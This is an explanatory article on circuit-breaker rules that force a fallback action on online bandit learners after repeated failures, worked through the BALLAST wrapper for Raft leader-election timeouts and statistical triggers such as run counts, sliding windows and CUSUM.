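# Circuit-breaker rules for online learning systems: forcing a safe fallback action after repeated failures

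## Learning on live systems and the circuit breaker

Circuit-breaker rules are safeguards for software that learns while it is in use. An online learning system tries different actions on the real system it controls, records the results, and increasingly chooses the actions that work. Some of these trials go badly and harm real users or machines. A circuit-breaker rule counts the bad results. After several in a row, it overrides the learning component and, for a set period, uses one cautious action that engineers chose beforehand. The rule combines two ideas that developed separately, the bandit problem in statistics and the circuit breaker in web-service engineering.

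### Bandits, regret and exploration

A bandit is a learning problem in which a program, the learner, repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Each action is called an arm, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem that can be simplified to three arms and used as an example here. A program sends users' requests to a group of servers, which are occasionally slow. If a server hasn't answered after a certain waiting time, the program sends a duplicate request to a second server and uses whichever answer arrives first. For each request, the learner chooses a short, medium or long waiting time. A long wait delays users whose server is slow, while a short one creates many duplicates that add to the servers' work. The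 learner gets a reward of 1 if the user has the answer within a target time, and 0 otherwise.

Regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If the best arm has an average reward of μ*, and the learner plays arm *i*, with average reward μᵢ, a total of *nᵢ* times in *n* steps, then its expected regret is

$$R = n\mu^{*} - \sum_i n_i\,\mu_i .$$

Suppose the medium wait succeeds on 80% of requests, the long wait on 70% and the short wait on 50%. If a learner handles 100 requests and chooses the medium wait 60 times, the long wait 30 times and the short wait 10 times, its regret is 30 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 6. On average, six more users get a late answer than if the learner had always chosen the medium wait.

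The obvious greedy strategy, which always plays the arm with the best average reward so far, can get stuck on the worse arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The learner tries each arm once. With probability ¼, the better arm gives 0 on that try, and the learner never plays it again. From then on it loses an average of ¼ per step. This happens because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. If it saw both rewards at every step, it would soon correct the mistake.

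A learner has to explore, which means choosing an arm to find out how good it is, at the risk of a bad result. The crudest way is to pick an arm at random on a small share of steps. This works, but the learner keeps trying arms that it already has good reason to rule out.

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, or UCB, direct exploration at the arms with the thinnest record. The learner gives each arm a score and plays the arm with the highest. In UCB1, a version due to Auer and colleagues (2002) that *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) restates, the score is

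$$\text{score}_i = \bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}} .$$

The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the learner plays the arm more often. Say the operators hand the learner a log of 100 earlier requests, in which the medium wait succeeded 48 times out of 60, the long one 21 times out of 30 and the short one 5 times out of 10. Twice the natural logarithm of 100 is 9.21, which gives these scores:

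| Waiting time | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.19 |
| Long | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Short | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

The learner plays the short wait, the arm with the worst average, because that average is still very uncertain after ten trials. If that request fails, the short wait's score drops to 1.37, which is still the highest. A second failure lowers it to 1.29, also still the highest. A third lowers it to 1.23, below the long wait's score, and the learner switches. By then, three users in a row have had a bad result even though the learner was working as designed.

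The method works well over a long run. As long as the true averages lie inside the confidence intervals, the loss at any step cannot exceed the width of the interval around the arm played. Either that arm is nearly as good as the best one, or its interval is wide and playing it narrows it. Foster and Rakhlin use this to show that total regret grows, up to a logarithmic factor, like the square root of the product of the number of arms and the number of steps, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

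Plain UCB looks for a single best arm. In a contextual bandit the learner first sees some features of the situation, such as the current load on the servers, and the best arm may depend on them. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, carried UCB over to this case with an algorithm named LinUCB. It treats the expected reward of an arm as a weighted sum of the features and estimates the weights from past trials. In a situation with feature vector *x*, the score of arm *a* is

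$$x^{\top}\hat{\theta}_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x} .$$

Here θ̂ₐ holds the estimated weights, and *Aₐ* is a matrix that accumulates the features of every situation in which the learner has played the arm. The operator sets α, which controls how much the learner explores. With a single feature that always equals 1, the bonus reduces to α/√(*nₐ* + 1), so it shrinks with the number of trials much as in UCB1. With real features, it stays large in situations unlike those on record. That is sensible for news stories, where Li and colleagues measured 12.5% more clicks than with a standard bandit that ignored context, on a Yahoo log of over 33 million events. It is more awkward on a system that can break, because an outage is usually an unfamiliar situation and the bonus may be largest just when the system is in trouble.

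### Why a live system is not a simulator

This would matter little in a simulator, where a bad trial only wastes some computing time, but many systems have no good simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives a data centre's cooling plant as an example of something too complex to model properly. The learning controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had to learn from the real equipment because it had no simulator. Even where a simulator exists, Hamadanian and colleagues note, what a system learns in it tends to work poorly in deployment because the two environments differ. Learning on the live system avoids these problems, but each exploratory action then affects someone's request or room temperature. Some of those actions last a long time, since Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention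 systems whose control steps run from an hour to several months.

Regret measures this kind of harm poorly because it adds up losses over the whole run regardless of when they occur. Three failures in a row count the same as three spread over a day, although a live system may easily tolerate the spread-out failures and crash under the consecutive ones.

The reason is that failures can cause more failures. If the learner tries a short wait before sending duplicate requests while the servers are busy, the duplicates lengthen the queues, so more requests exceed the waiting time and produce more duplicates. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by engineers at a large cloud company, describes a rare class of outage in which something like a storm of repeated requests keeps the system degraded after the original cause has gone. Hamadanian and colleagues found that in a simulated server group,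 the response time of the slowest requests could grow without limit when a learner explored with no safeguard. A degraded state also spoils the learner's data, because once the queues are full, every waiting time produces failures, including the one that would have been best an hour earlier.

The environment also changes. In the cooling project, weather, load, equipment performance and sensor calibration all drift. UCB's guarantee assumes that each arm's average reward stays constant, and Foster and Rakhlin don't cover changing environments. When conditions change, a long record slows the learner's response. If an arm has 4,000 successes in 5,000 trials and then starts failing every time, 100 straight failures only lower its average from 0.80 to 0.78. Learners designed for changing conditions therefore discount old data or start exploring again when they detect a change. Either way, they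 again incur the losses that come with exploration.

### The software circuit breaker

Engineers of web services had already seen a version of the self-feeding failure. A large website consists of many programs that call one another over a network. When one stops responding, its callers wait, use up their own memory and connections, and fail in turn. A circuit breaker is a small piece of code that sits between a caller and the program it calls, and blocks further calls after repeated failures.

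A circuit breaker has three states, whose names follow electrical usage and so seem reversed at first. In the closed state, which is the normal one, the circuit is complete and calls go through. The breaker counts failures and moves to open when the count reaches a threshold. In the open state, it makes no calls to the service and immediately returns an error to the caller. When a timer runs out, it moves to half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it moves to closed and resets the count. If one fails, it returns to open and restarts the timer. The breaker never moves directly from open to closed automatically, although operators can usually force that change by hand.

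Circuit breakers differ in what makes them open. The sample code in *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) opens the breaker after five consecutive timeouts and resets the count to zero after any successful call. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* instead counts failures within a time window, even if successes occur between them. The breakers surveyed in *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) can also open when responses are too slow.

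Electrical circuit breakers protect houses from fire. The heat a current produces in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, and people in early electrified homes plugged in so many appliances that the wires in the walls could set the house on fire. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* opens its circuit-breaker section with this history, and O'Reilly's *Pattern5.2 Circuit Breaker* reproduces that section. A household breaker stays off until someone resets it, but Fowler points out that a software breaker can use its half-open state to test for itself whether the trouble is over.

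Most writers credit the software pattern to Nygard's book, which Toolshed Technologies (2007) was promoting as new that May. Fowler says only that Nygard "popularized" it. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker doubts that the pattern originated in the book. He names no earlier source, though, and had no copy available to check whom Nygard credits.

Stock exchanges also use the term "circuit breaker" for rules that halt trading after a steep fall in prices. In AI safety, it can refer to a way of training language models so that the internal representations behind harmful output are diverted before they can produce it. Neither use involves a learner that chooses among arms and switches to a fallback.

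### From breaker to wrapper

Engineers apply a circuit breaker to a learner by adding a wrapper, code that can override the learner's choices. Normally, the wrapper passes each choice through and keeps count of the results. When a set condition holds, such as a certain number of failures in a row, the wrapper trips and plays the fallback arm, a conservative action fixed in advance. It forces that arm for a period called the cooldown, and then the learner chooses again.

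The wrapper closely resembles the three-state breaker, with one difference. A software breaker stops calls to the failing service, which gives the service time to recover, and the caller receives an error message or, in a variant that Microsoft describes, a default value. A wrapper around a learner can't simply stop acting, because the underlying system needs an action at every step. In the example, every request needs a rule for when to send a duplicate, even if the rule is never to send one. The wrapper can only replace the learner's choice with another action, which can help or harm the system throughout the cooldown.

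The safeguard that Hamadanian and colleagues used for their server group overrode the learner and switched duplicates off as soon as any server's queue grew past 50 requests. The learner regained control once every queue was below 3. Wang (2025), in *BALLAST*, uses a wrapper that counts consecutive failures instead of checking queues. The wrapper surrounds a LinUCB learner that sets timeouts for Raft, a protocol that a group of servers uses to elect a leader.

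## The basic rule: after three failures, force the safe arm

Wang, of the database company PingCAP, released BALLAST in December 2025. It is a good case for studying the rule in detail because its wrapper has only two settings and Wang measured what happens without the wrapper. The wrapper counts failed elections among servers as failures.

### Leader elections in Raft

A database that has to survive the loss of a machine keeps copies of its data on several servers, often five. The copies stay identical only if every server applies the same requests in the same order. In Raft, one server, the leader, sets that order and the others follow it. Without a leader, the database can't accept new data.

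The leader regularly sends each follower a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. Each follower restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer runs out, the follower assumes the leader has failed and becomes a candidate. It votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes. Each server has one vote per election, and a candidate with votes from more than half of the servers becomes the leader.

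If two timers run out at almost the same time, both followers become candidates and may split the vote, leaving neither with a majority. The candidates then wait for their timers to run out again before retrying, and the database has no leader while they wait. To make split votes rarer, each server picks its timeout at random from a range, so one timer usually runs out well before the others.

The width of the range matters a great deal. Suppose two followers start their timers together, and a request for votes takes 50 ms to travel between them. If the second timer runs out within 50 ms of the first, both become candidates. When both pick uniformly from a range *w* milliseconds wide, the probability of this is

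$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{50}{w}\right)^2 .$$

For a range of 150–300 ms, that comes to 56%. It falls to 31% for 300–600 ms and 16% for 600–1200 ms.

The length of the timeout matters too. Shiozaki and Nakamura (2025), in *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover*, explain that a timeout shorter than a message's round trip makes followers start elections against a healthy leader, while a very long one leaves the database idle after every real crash. In one of their tests, the round trip gradually rose from 50 to 200 ms. A cluster with a fixed 100 ms timeout was out of service for about 15 minutes, although its leader never crashed.

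A bad election timeout can only cause downtime. Raft's voting rules allow at most one leader per election regardless of the timeout, so the copies of the data can't diverge. This makes it fairly safe to let a learner experiment with elections.

### Timeouts as arms

BALLAST gives every server its own LinUCB learner with three arms, each a timeout range: 150–300 ms (aggressive), 300–600 ms (moderate) and 600–1200 ms (conservative). The server picks its timeout at random within the chosen range. The conservative arm is the fallback, although it isn't especially cautious compared with deployed software. The default election timeout in etcd, a widely used database built on Raft, is 1000 ms, randomly varied between 1000 and 2000 ms.

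The learner's inputs are four features: the average gap between recent heartbeats, how much those gaps vary, the time since the last heartbeat, and the number of consecutive failed elections. The wrapper uses the last of these, so the learner could in principle learn without the wrapper that longer timeouts work better after failures.

After each election attempt, the learner gets the reward

$$r = w_s\,[\text{success}] - w_\ell \cdot \text{latency} - w_{sv}\,[\text{split vote}] .$$

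Each bracket equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and latency is in milliseconds. Wang sets *w*ₛ to 1, *w*ₗ to 0.002 and *w*ₛᵥ to 1. An attempt that produces a leader in 100 ms therefore gets a reward of 0.8, and one that takes 500 ms gets 0. A failed attempt lasting 250 ms gets −1.5.

"Split vote" here covers every attempt in which the candidate's timer runs out before there is a leader, because a server can't easily distinguish a tied vote from a lost message. When Wang sorted BALLAST's failed elections in the main test by likely cause, only about 30% looked like real contests between candidates. In the rest, the request for votes had reached fewer than half of the other servers. The wrapper counts both kinds. A longer timeout helps with ties and slow messages, but not with lost messages.

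### The wrapper, step by step

For each election attempt, a server goes through these steps:

1. It reads the four features.
2. During a cooldown, it chooses the conservative arm. Otherwise, it chooses the arm with the highest LinUCB score.
3. It picks a timeout at random from that arm's range and runs the election.
4. If there is a leader before the timer runs out, it resets its failure count to zero. During a cooldown, it also reduces the number of successes still needed by one.
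5. If the timer runs out first, it adds one to the failure count. When the count reaches three, it starts a cooldown of two successes.
6. It calculates the reward and updates its estimate for the arm it has just played.

The wrapper has two settings, the number of failures that trip it (*F* = 3) and the number of successes that end the cooldown (2). The last step also applies during a cooldown, so the learner keeps collecting data about the conservative arm but gets none about the other two.

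The following table traces ten attempts by one server, with invented results.

| Attempt | Arm | Chosen by | Result | Failures in a row | Successes still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggressive | Learner | Leader | 0 | – |
| 2 | Aggressive | Learner | Failure | 1 | – |
| 3 | Aggressive | Learner | Failure | 2 | – |
| 4 | Moderate | Learner | Failure | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Conservative | Wrapper | Failure | 4 | 2 |
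| 6 | Conservative | Wrapper | Leader | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Conservative | Wrapper | Failure | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Conservative | Wrapper | Leader | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Moderate | Learner | Leader | 0 | – |
| 10 | Aggressive | Learner | Failure | 1 | – |

The wrapper trips at the end of attempt 4. If attempt 3 had succeeded, the count would have reset to zero and the learner would have kept choosing the arms. The cooldown needs two successes but lasts four attempts, because attempts 5 and 7 fail. At attempt 9 the learner gets all three arms back at once, because BALLAST has no equivalent of a software breaker's half-open state.

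If each failed attempt in the trace lasts as long as its timeout, the three failures before the trip take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in total. Attempt 5, the first under the wrapper, uses the safe arm and also fails, which takes another 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, as long as the three earlier failures combined.

### A cooldown that counts successes

Only successes shorten the cooldown, so it never ends if the safe arm keeps failing. Suppose the network becomes so slow that even 1200 ms is too short for an election. Every forced attempt then fails, and the server keeps playing the safe arm because it still needs two successes. The rule has no time limit or second fallback. Even if the learner regained control, it couldn't choose a longer timeout, because none of the arms has one. If the problem were something other than delay, though, a different arm might have succeeded by chance.

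The cooldown can also continue long after the trouble is over, because a healthy cluster doesn't hold elections. After a forced election produces a stable leader, the server still needs one more success to end the cooldown, and it may not get the chance until that leader fails. If the leader runs for three months, the cooldown can last that long. The server then uses its longest timeout for the next crash, even if the network has been fast the whole time.

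The simulation shows signs of this. In Wang's main test, periods of forced safe choices averaged 22.5 seconds (95% confidence interval 17.2 to 27.1), although each run was only 60 seconds long and a single conservative timeout lasts at most 1.2 seconds. A server with a long timeout is also less likely than its neighbours to start the next election, which would make the cooldown even longer if only the server's own elections count towards it.

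Dynatune, Shiozaki and Nakamura's system, handles the same problem without a learner. Each follower measures the round-trip time to the leader and sets its timeout to the average plus two standard deviations. When its timer runs out, it starts an election, discards its measurements and returns to the default timeout of 1000 ms, so in effect it trips after one failure. It goes back to a tuned timeout once the heartbeats have brought ten new measurements. This takes about a second with a healthy leader and etcd's default of one heartbeat every 100 ms.

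Such a sensitive trigger produces false trips, but they do little harm here. In one test, the round-trip time jumped from 50 to 500 ms, so the followers' timers ran out even though the leader was healthy. Before starting a full election, the followers checked whether a majority of servers had also lost contact with the leader. Heartbeats arrived during this check and the followers did not go ahead with the election, so the cluster had no downtime.

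### Results in simulation

Wang tested BALLAST mainly in a simulator that follows every message between the servers. In the main scenario, which is deliberately hard, a wide-area network sometimes delays messages for a long time, a server crashes and restarts, a network fault separates some servers from the rest, and conditions change halfway through. Each method ran 30 times with different random seeds, and all methods faced the same faults. Wang used separate runs to tune the competing methods that had adjustable thresholds.

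The simulator counts a cluster as writable when more than half of its servers have received a message from the same leader within the last 150 ms. Recovery time is the length of an interruption, and the unwritable fraction is the share of the run when the cluster can't accept new data.

| Method | Mean recovery time (ms) | Unwritable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random timeouts | 1100 | 0.3586 |
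| Thompson sampling with the same wrapper | 502.4 | 0.1594 |
| Backoff | 442.6 | 0.1712 |
| Static conservative timeout | 310.6 | 0.0377 |
| Dynatune-style, timeout only | 226.6 | 0.0307 |
| Quantile rule | 194.5 | 0.0314 |
| BALLAST | 153.8 | 0.0416 |
| Dynatune-style, timeout and heartbeat | 105.8 | 0.0594 |

BALLAST recovered about seven times as fast as standard random timeouts and twice as fast as the static conservative timeout. In a 60-second run, though, the cluster was unwritable for about 2.5 seconds with BALLAST and 2.3 seconds with the static timeout, a difference well within the confidence intervals. The quantile rule, which has no learner, did slightly better than both, at 1.9 seconds. It sets the timeout to between 3 and 10 times the 90th-percentile delay of recent heartbeats.

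The two measures rank the methods differently because some methods have more interruptions than others. Dividing the total unwritable time by the average interruption length gives roughly 16 interruptions per run for BALLAST and 7 for the static timeout, though BALLAST's are shorter. Over all 30 runs, the longest single interruption was 2.2 seconds with BALLAST and 3.5 seconds with the static timeout, but in their worst runs, BALLAST was unwritable for 12% of the time and the static timeout for 8%.

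Shiozaki and Nakamura point out that the Dynatune-style methods have the best figure in each column. These methods are simplified versions of Dynatune that Wang wrote for the simulator, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the full system would perform.

BALLAST compares less well with the static timeout as clusters grow. The main scenario used clusters of five, seven and nine servers. With 21 servers and 10 runs, Wang measured an unwritable fraction of 0.1570 for BALLAST and 0.0328 for the static timeout. The static timeout also recovered faster, in 155 ms compared with 285 ms. With more servers, timers have more chances to coincide, and each server's learner experiments independently. A variant with longer timeouts and more randomness reduced the unwritable fraction to 0.0432. The choice of arms also matters in the smaller clusters of the main scenario, where raising all three ranges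 lowered the unwritable fraction from 0.0416 to 0.0297 but slowed recovery to 185 ms.

### What the wrapper contributes

These results are for the learner and the wrapper together. A comparison with Thompson sampling, which chooses arms at random in proportion to how likely each is to be the best, gives a first indication of how much the wrapper can do alone. Wang put the same wrapper around a Thompson sampling learner, and it took over three times as long to recover as BALLAST and was unwritable for almost four times as long. It also did much worse than the static conservative timeout. So the wrapper didn't bring a poor learner up to the level of its own fallback arm, even though it could force that arm after every third consecutive failure.

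Wang also tested BALLAST without the wrapper in a scenario with repeated network splits and changing conditions. Removing the wrapper cut mean recovery time by 7.9% and unwritable time by 6.2%, but raised the split-vote rate by 22.55%. Wang concludes that the wrapper trades some speed for stability.

The timeouts help explain this result. They average 225 ms on the aggressive arm and 900 ms on the conservative arm, so a server can fail four aggressive attempts in the time it takes to fail one conservative attempt. More elections fail without the wrapper, but each failure takes less time and the next attempt comes soon. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang treats recovery and unwritable time as the main measures of availability and the split-vote rate as a diagnostic. By that standard, the wrapper made the system slightly worse in this scenario.

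The 8% difference may be noise. Changes to other settings had far larger effects, and some of them are hard to explain. Recovery improved by about 37% when Wang made the learner explore more, and by about 38% when Wang made it explore less. The comparison also uses averages, but a guardrail is meant to prevent rare disasters. If the wrapper prevented one very long outage in a thousand, these averages would be unlikely to show it.

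In a similar scenario, Wang varied the wrapper's two settings, with these changes relative to the default of three failures and two successes:

| Setting | Mean recovery time | Unwritable time | Split-vote rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip after 2 failures | −0.5% | −7.6% | −7.8% |
| Trip after 4 failures | −5.9% | −6.5% | +0.7% |
| Cooldown of 1 success | +0.1% | +3.8% | +1.0% |
| Cooldown of 4 successes | +0.3% | −0.1% | +0.1% |

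Thresholds of two and four failures both gave less unwritable time than three, so these results don't show that three is the right number. Wang advises operators that a smaller *F* tends to reduce unwritable time and a larger one tends to speed up recovery. The recovery figures fit that advice, but unwritable time also fell when *F* rose to four. The length of the cooldown made almost no difference, possibly because elections are too infrequent in a short run for many cooldowns to end, whether they require two successes or four.

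Several servers can be in a cooldown at the same time, because each has its own wrapper and the wrappers don't coordinate. Wang reports that this overlap stays low in the main scenario. Forced periods last more than a third of a run on average, so the low overlap suggests that trips were fairly rare and that BALLAST's results in that scenario come more from the learner and its arms than from the wrapper.

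Wang also tested erasing what a server had learned whenever it restarted. A new learner scores all three arms equally, and BALLAST breaks ties by taking the first arm on the list, the aggressive one. Over five runs, recovery took 244 ms with the resets and 250 ms without, so the resets did no visible harm. Wang credits the wrapper with keeping the new learners stable, which may be right, but the test didn't include a version with resets and no wrapper.

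### When the safe arm itself fails

The wrapper relies on the conservative arm being safe. To see what happens when timers coincide, Wang narrowed every timeout range to 1 ms around its midpoint, which made the conservative arm a timeout of almost exactly 900 ms on every server. Wang then repeated the test with at least 20 ms of random variation, or jitter, in each timeout. Each method had 10 runs.

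| Method | Recovery, 1 ms range | Unwritable fraction | Split-vote rate | Recovery, 20 ms jitter | Unwritable fraction | Split-vote rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static conservative timeout | 60,000 ms | 0.9058 | 100% | 35,779 ms | 0.8707 | 79% |
| BALLAST | 24,298 ms | 0.6790 | 45% | 238.5 ms | 0.4062 | 5% |
| Standard random timeouts | 727.9 ms | 0.3621 | 18% | 431.4 ms | 0.3243 | 11% |
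| Quantile rule | 132.1 ms | 0.2402 | 2% | 132.1 ms | 0.2402 | 2% |

With 1 ms ranges, the static conservative timeout, which had been among the better methods in the main scenario, failed in every election, and its recovery time was the full length of the run. BALLAST took about 24 seconds to recover on average, with a confidence interval from 6 to 42 seconds. These figures are what one would expect if four of the ten runs never recovered and the other six recovered in about half a second.

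The wrapper's logic could produce such runs. After three failures, a server switches to the conservative arm. If the others do the same, all their timers expire together after about 900 ms, the votes split again, and no server gets the successes it needs to end its cooldown. This explanation is likely but not established, because Wang doesn't trace the individual runs. It would be an example of the endless cooldown described above, in which the forced action keeps the failures going.

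The 20 ms of jitter ended BALLAST's deadlock, bringing its recovery time down to 0.24 seconds and its split-vote rate to 5%. Wang describes this as restoring stability, which is true of the elections, but most of the downtime remained. The cluster was still unwritable for 41% of the time, about ten times as much as in the main scenario and more than with standard random timeouts. Dividing total downtime by average recovery time, as before, gives around 100 short interruptions a minute.

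### Tests on real servers

Wang also built BALLAST into etcd's Raft software and ran it on three servers on one physical machine, with artificial delays and faults like those of the main scenario. Over 10 runs, BALLAST recovered in 588 ms on average. Backoff, which lengthens the timeout after failures without learning, took 681 ms, standard random timeouts 911 ms and the static timeout 1293 ms. BALLAST's confidence interval overlaps backoff's but lies below the other two.

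Wang notes that the direction of the results matches the simulator, which is true for BALLAST compared with random timeouts. However, the static timeout was much faster than random timeouts in the simulator but was the slowest method on real software. The simulator therefore may not reliably predict how well a long timeout works, including the one the wrapper uses as its fallback.

BALLAST's advantage disappeared on Amazon's cloud. Wang ran the same software on three machines in two data-centre zones in one region, with only natural network delays. Random timeouts recovered in 2306 ms, backoff in 2308 ms, BALLAST in 2385 ms and the static timeout in 2644 ms. The differences between the first three are well within the margin of error. Wang presents this test as a check that BALLAST does no harm under normal conditions. The results support that, at least for a small cluster over 10 runs, but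 they give an operator no reason to install a learner.

Two more tests, run on one machine with artificial delays, added a light workload and the preliminary check that followers make before a full election. etcd supports this check, but the first prototype had switched it off. With five servers, backoff recovered in 506 ms and BALLAST in 609 ms. With seven, the times were 342 and 539 ms. There were only five runs of each and the intervals overlap widely, so the tests don't establish that backoff is faster. They do show that a rule with no learner, which lengthens the timeout step by step, can compete with a learner with a wrapper.

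BALLAST adds little overhead. In the etcd prototype, choosing an arm took 14 microseconds on average, although a rare delay on the busy machine made one choice take 22 ms.

Wang describes the wrapper only as "an operational guardrail validated empirically in our scenarios". The paper gives no formal guarantee that the learners converge or that the wrapper limits the damage, because each server's experiments change the conditions that the other servers learn from. Wang suggests conservative bandits, which limit a learner's losses relative to a baseline policy, as a possible, more formal replacement. The tests use a fixed set of servers. Wang warns that when operators add or remove servers, a long cooldown could delay a needed change of leader.

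## When a run of failures is evidence that something is wrong

A healthy system occasionally fails three times in a row by chance. A trigger is therefore a statistical test, which can trip while the learner is working normally (a false trip) or trip too late after a real problem starts. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the problem and the trip. The chance of a false trip and the detection delay are both easy to calculate if failures are independent, meaning that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next.

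### How long a run takes to appear

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p* and the wrapper trips after *F* failures in a row. Whenever the count stands at zero, the next *F* attempts all fail with probability *p*^*F*, and the wrapper trips. Otherwise a success comes first and the count starts again. The number of successes before the trip therefore averages (1 − *p*^*F*)/*p*^*F*, a result that *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves with successes and failures swapped. Since successes make up a share 1 − *p* of all attempts on average, the expected number of attempts before a trip is

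$$\frac{1-p^F}{(1-p)\,p^F} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p^F} .$$

For *p* = 0.1 and *F* = 3, this is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 attempts. Other values are:

| Failure rate | *F* = 2 | *F* = 3 | *F* = 4 | *F* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 | 111,110 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 51 | 175 | 586 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

Suppose a system normally fails 10% of the time and a fault raises this to 50%. If the breaker trips after *F* = 3 consecutive failures, false trips come about 1,110 attempts apart and detecting the fault takes 14 attempts on average. Raising *F* to 4 makes false trips ten times rarer but only about doubles the detection delay. In a total outage, where every attempt fails, the higher threshold adds one attempt to the delay. Raising *F* helps much less if the system fails 30% of the time when healthy. False trips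 then come about every 51 attempts with *F* = 3, and raising *F* to 4 makes them only about three times rarer.

Actual times vary widely around these averages. When the average is 1,110 attempts, the standard deviation is about 1,108, according to a formula on the blog Abrazolica. Half of all false trips in that case come within the first 770 attempts, and about 8.5% come within the first 100.

How long 1,110 attempts take depends on how often the learner acts. A server that holds one election a month would take 92 years to reach that number. In the earlier example of duplicate requests, even the best waiting time fails on 20% of requests, so the wrapper would trip by chance about once every 155 requests. At 100 requests a second, that is every second or two. In Wang's main scenario, 27.6% of BALLAST's elections failed, so if failures were independent, a server's wrapper would trip about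 once every 64 attempts.

A trip is also weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. If a healthy system fails 10% of the time and a faulty one fails 50% of the time, three failures in a row are 125 times as likely when the system is faulty. But if the system is faulty only one time in a thousand, the chance that it is faulty after three failures is still about 11%. The share of trips that are false rises as real faults become rarer.

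### The pattern that never trips

A run counter resets to zero at each success. If a system repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds once, it fails two thirds of the time, but the count never exceeds two. Independent failures at the same rate would trip the wrapper after about seven attempts on average.

Such a pattern can easily arise when a program sends requests to three servers in rotation and two are down, so that only every third request succeeds. A learner can also produce it by trying two bad arms and then a good one. Lowering *F* to 2 detects this pattern, but it makes false trips ten times as frequent at a 10% failure rate and still does not detect single failures that alternate with single successes.

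### Counting failures in a window

A sliding window keeps the last few results and ignores their order. Suppose the wrapper trips when at least three of the last five attempts have failed. Any five consecutive attempts in the fail-fail-succeed pattern include at least three failures, so the wrapper trips. If it doesn't wait for the window to fill, it can trip as early as the fourth attempt.

The drawback is more false trips. With a 10% failure rate, 0.86% of windows contain three or more failures. These windows come in clusters because neighbouring windows share most of their results, so the average time to the first false trip is about 243 attempts rather than 116. That is less than a quarter of the average time for a rule that requires three failures in a row.

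Deployed circuit breakers often use much larger windows. The *CircuitBreaker* in Resilience4j, a Java library, opens by default when at least 50% of the last 100 calls have failed, and never before it has recorded 100 calls. If a service that normally fails 10% of the time stops working altogether, the breaker opens after about 45 failed calls. A busy website makes that many calls in a moment, but a learner that acts once an hour would take almost two days.

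The threshold has to fit the normal failure rate. In the .NET circuit breaker that Microsoft (2025) describes, the default threshold is a 10% failure rate. A service that normally fails 10% of the time would reach that threshold in more than half of all windows of 100 calls.

### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, has no fixed window. The operator chooses a normal failure rate *p*₀ and a faulty rate *p*₁ that the test should detect. The wrapper then keeps a running score, which starts at zero and never falls below it:

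$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + W_n), \qquad W_n = \begin{cases} \ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{after a failure} \\ \ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big) & \text{after a success.} \end{cases}$$

Each weight measures how much more likely the latest result is under the faulty failure rate than under the normal one. With a normal rate of *p*₀ = 0.1 and a faulty rate of *p*₁ = 0.5, a failure adds 1.61 to the score and a success subtracts 0.59. On the fail-fail-succeed pattern, the score goes 1.61, 3.22, 2.63, 4.24, 5.85, so a threshold of 4.5 trips the wrapper at the fifth attempt. A success removes about a third of what one failure added, whereas it resets a run counter to zero.

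For independent failures, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Attempts between false trips (10% failures) | Average delay (50% failures) | Fail-fail-succeed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 110 | 6 | Trips at attempt 2 |
| 3 in a row | 1,110 | 14 | Never trips |
| 3 of the last 5 | 243 | 7.3 | Trips at attempt 4 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.5 | 530 | 8.6 | Trips at attempt 5 |

Three failures in a row add 4.83, so this CUSUM always trips at least as early as the three-failure rule, but it has more false trips, which a higher threshold would reduce. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that when both failure rates are known, no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

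Statisticians have long used CUSUM to monitor yes-or-no outcomes. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) identifies surgery as the first major application, where statisticians tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level. More recently, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) used it to raise alarms about language-model agents while they work.

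Its weakness is that the operator must supply the two rates. With the weights above, the score tends to rise only when more than about 27% of attempts fail, so the test responds slowly to an increase from 10% to 20%. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that estimates the size of the increase from the data. This avoids a wrong guess about the size, but the version can be unstable early on, when there are few results.

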